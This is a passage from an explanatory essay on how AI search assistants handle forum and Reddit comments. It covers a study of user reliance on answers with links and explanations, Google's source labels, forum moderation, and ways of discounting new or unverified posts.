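An assistant can also include a doubtful comment and label it as one user's claim. It might write: "Norvale's contract charges $15 for each remaining month. In a 2023 Reddit thread, one user said 30 days' notice was enough, but another reported a $180 bill in 2024." This answer is one sentence longer, but it gives the customer the dates, the disagreement and the kind of source behind each claim.

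It is less clear whether readers would use that information. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people difficult factual questions and answers from an invented assistant, half of which were wrong. Some answers came with an explanation, some with three links, and some with both.

| What people saw | Agreed with right answers (%) | Agreed with wrong answers (%) |
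|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2 | 78.2 |
| Answer and links | 73.4 | 68.2 |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2 | 82.8 |
| Answer, explanation and links | 79.9 | 76.9 |

Links helped people judge which answers to accept, but the improvement was small when the answer also included an explanation, as assistants' answers nearly always do. People still accepted 77% of the wrong answers, partly because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong.

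Links also made people more confident when the assistant was wrong. When it gave no explanation, links raised people's confidence in their own final answers to those questions from 4.92 to 5.43 on a seven-point scale. Most people never opened a link (189 of the 308). When the assistant was wrong, those who opened links got 37% of the questions right, compared with 24% for those who had links but didn't open them. The links mostly led to accurate pages, so a link to a mistaken thread might not help.

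Visible contradictions had a larger effect. Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers happened to contradict themselves, for example by giving population figures that didn't fit the conclusion. People agreed with those answers 70% of the time, compared with 83% for wrong answers with consistent explanations. This is some reason to think that showing disagreement among commenters would make readers more careful. But it could also make them doubt correct answers, which the experiment couldn't test because none of the explanations for correct answers contradicted themselves.

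Kim and colleagues didn't label any source as a forum, and no published experiment seems to have tested whether such labels help readers judge an answer. Google still labels its previews of discussions with the writer's name or handle, or the name of the community. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Overviews With Author Names & Source (Again)* (2026) reported in May that AI Overviews were also showing authors' names beside citations to LinkedIn and Medium, where anyone can publish.

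A handle shows the reader that a person wrote the comment, which is useful, but not whether that person was ever a Norvale customer. The heading above the quotation can undo that benefit. According to Engadget's *Google's AI search results will now turn to Reddit for expert advice*, Google's sample screenshot put quotations from forums, blogs and Reddit under the title "Expert Advice". Readers who take that title literally will trust an anonymous comment more than they would on Reddit itself.

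### What forums can do

Forums can remove bad posts before any assistant reads them. Some have recently tightened their rules because of AI search, for example by banning new peptide posts or creating schemes for companies to post under their own names. Reddit's removal totals don't show how many planted comments stay up long enough for a search engine to store them.

Moderation probably varies too much between communities for one figure to mean much. Zhang and colleagues cite Corsi and others, who found that Reddit communities with well-established institutions did more to police misinformation themselves, while other communities consistently upvoted content from low-credibility sources. An assistant could give more weight to threads from well-moderated communities, though nobody appears to have tried this.

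Verifying accounts solves only part of the problem. Checking that a person runs each account would stop bots, but some marketing agencies pay real people to post. Checking credentials, as r/AskDocs does, doesn't guarantee good replies. Reddit's new limits on automated access mainly affect programs that read the site, so they may do little about programs that post. A rule like the one Community Notes uses, which requires agreement between people who usually disagree, would make brigading harder but needs rating histories that ordinary threads lack.

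Assistants could also ignore comments less than a day old, to give moderators and other users time to act. On the breast cancer list and Stack Overflow, readers often pointed out mistakes within a day. The delay would do no harm when someone asks about a two-year contract, but during a broadband outage it would exclude all the useful posts.
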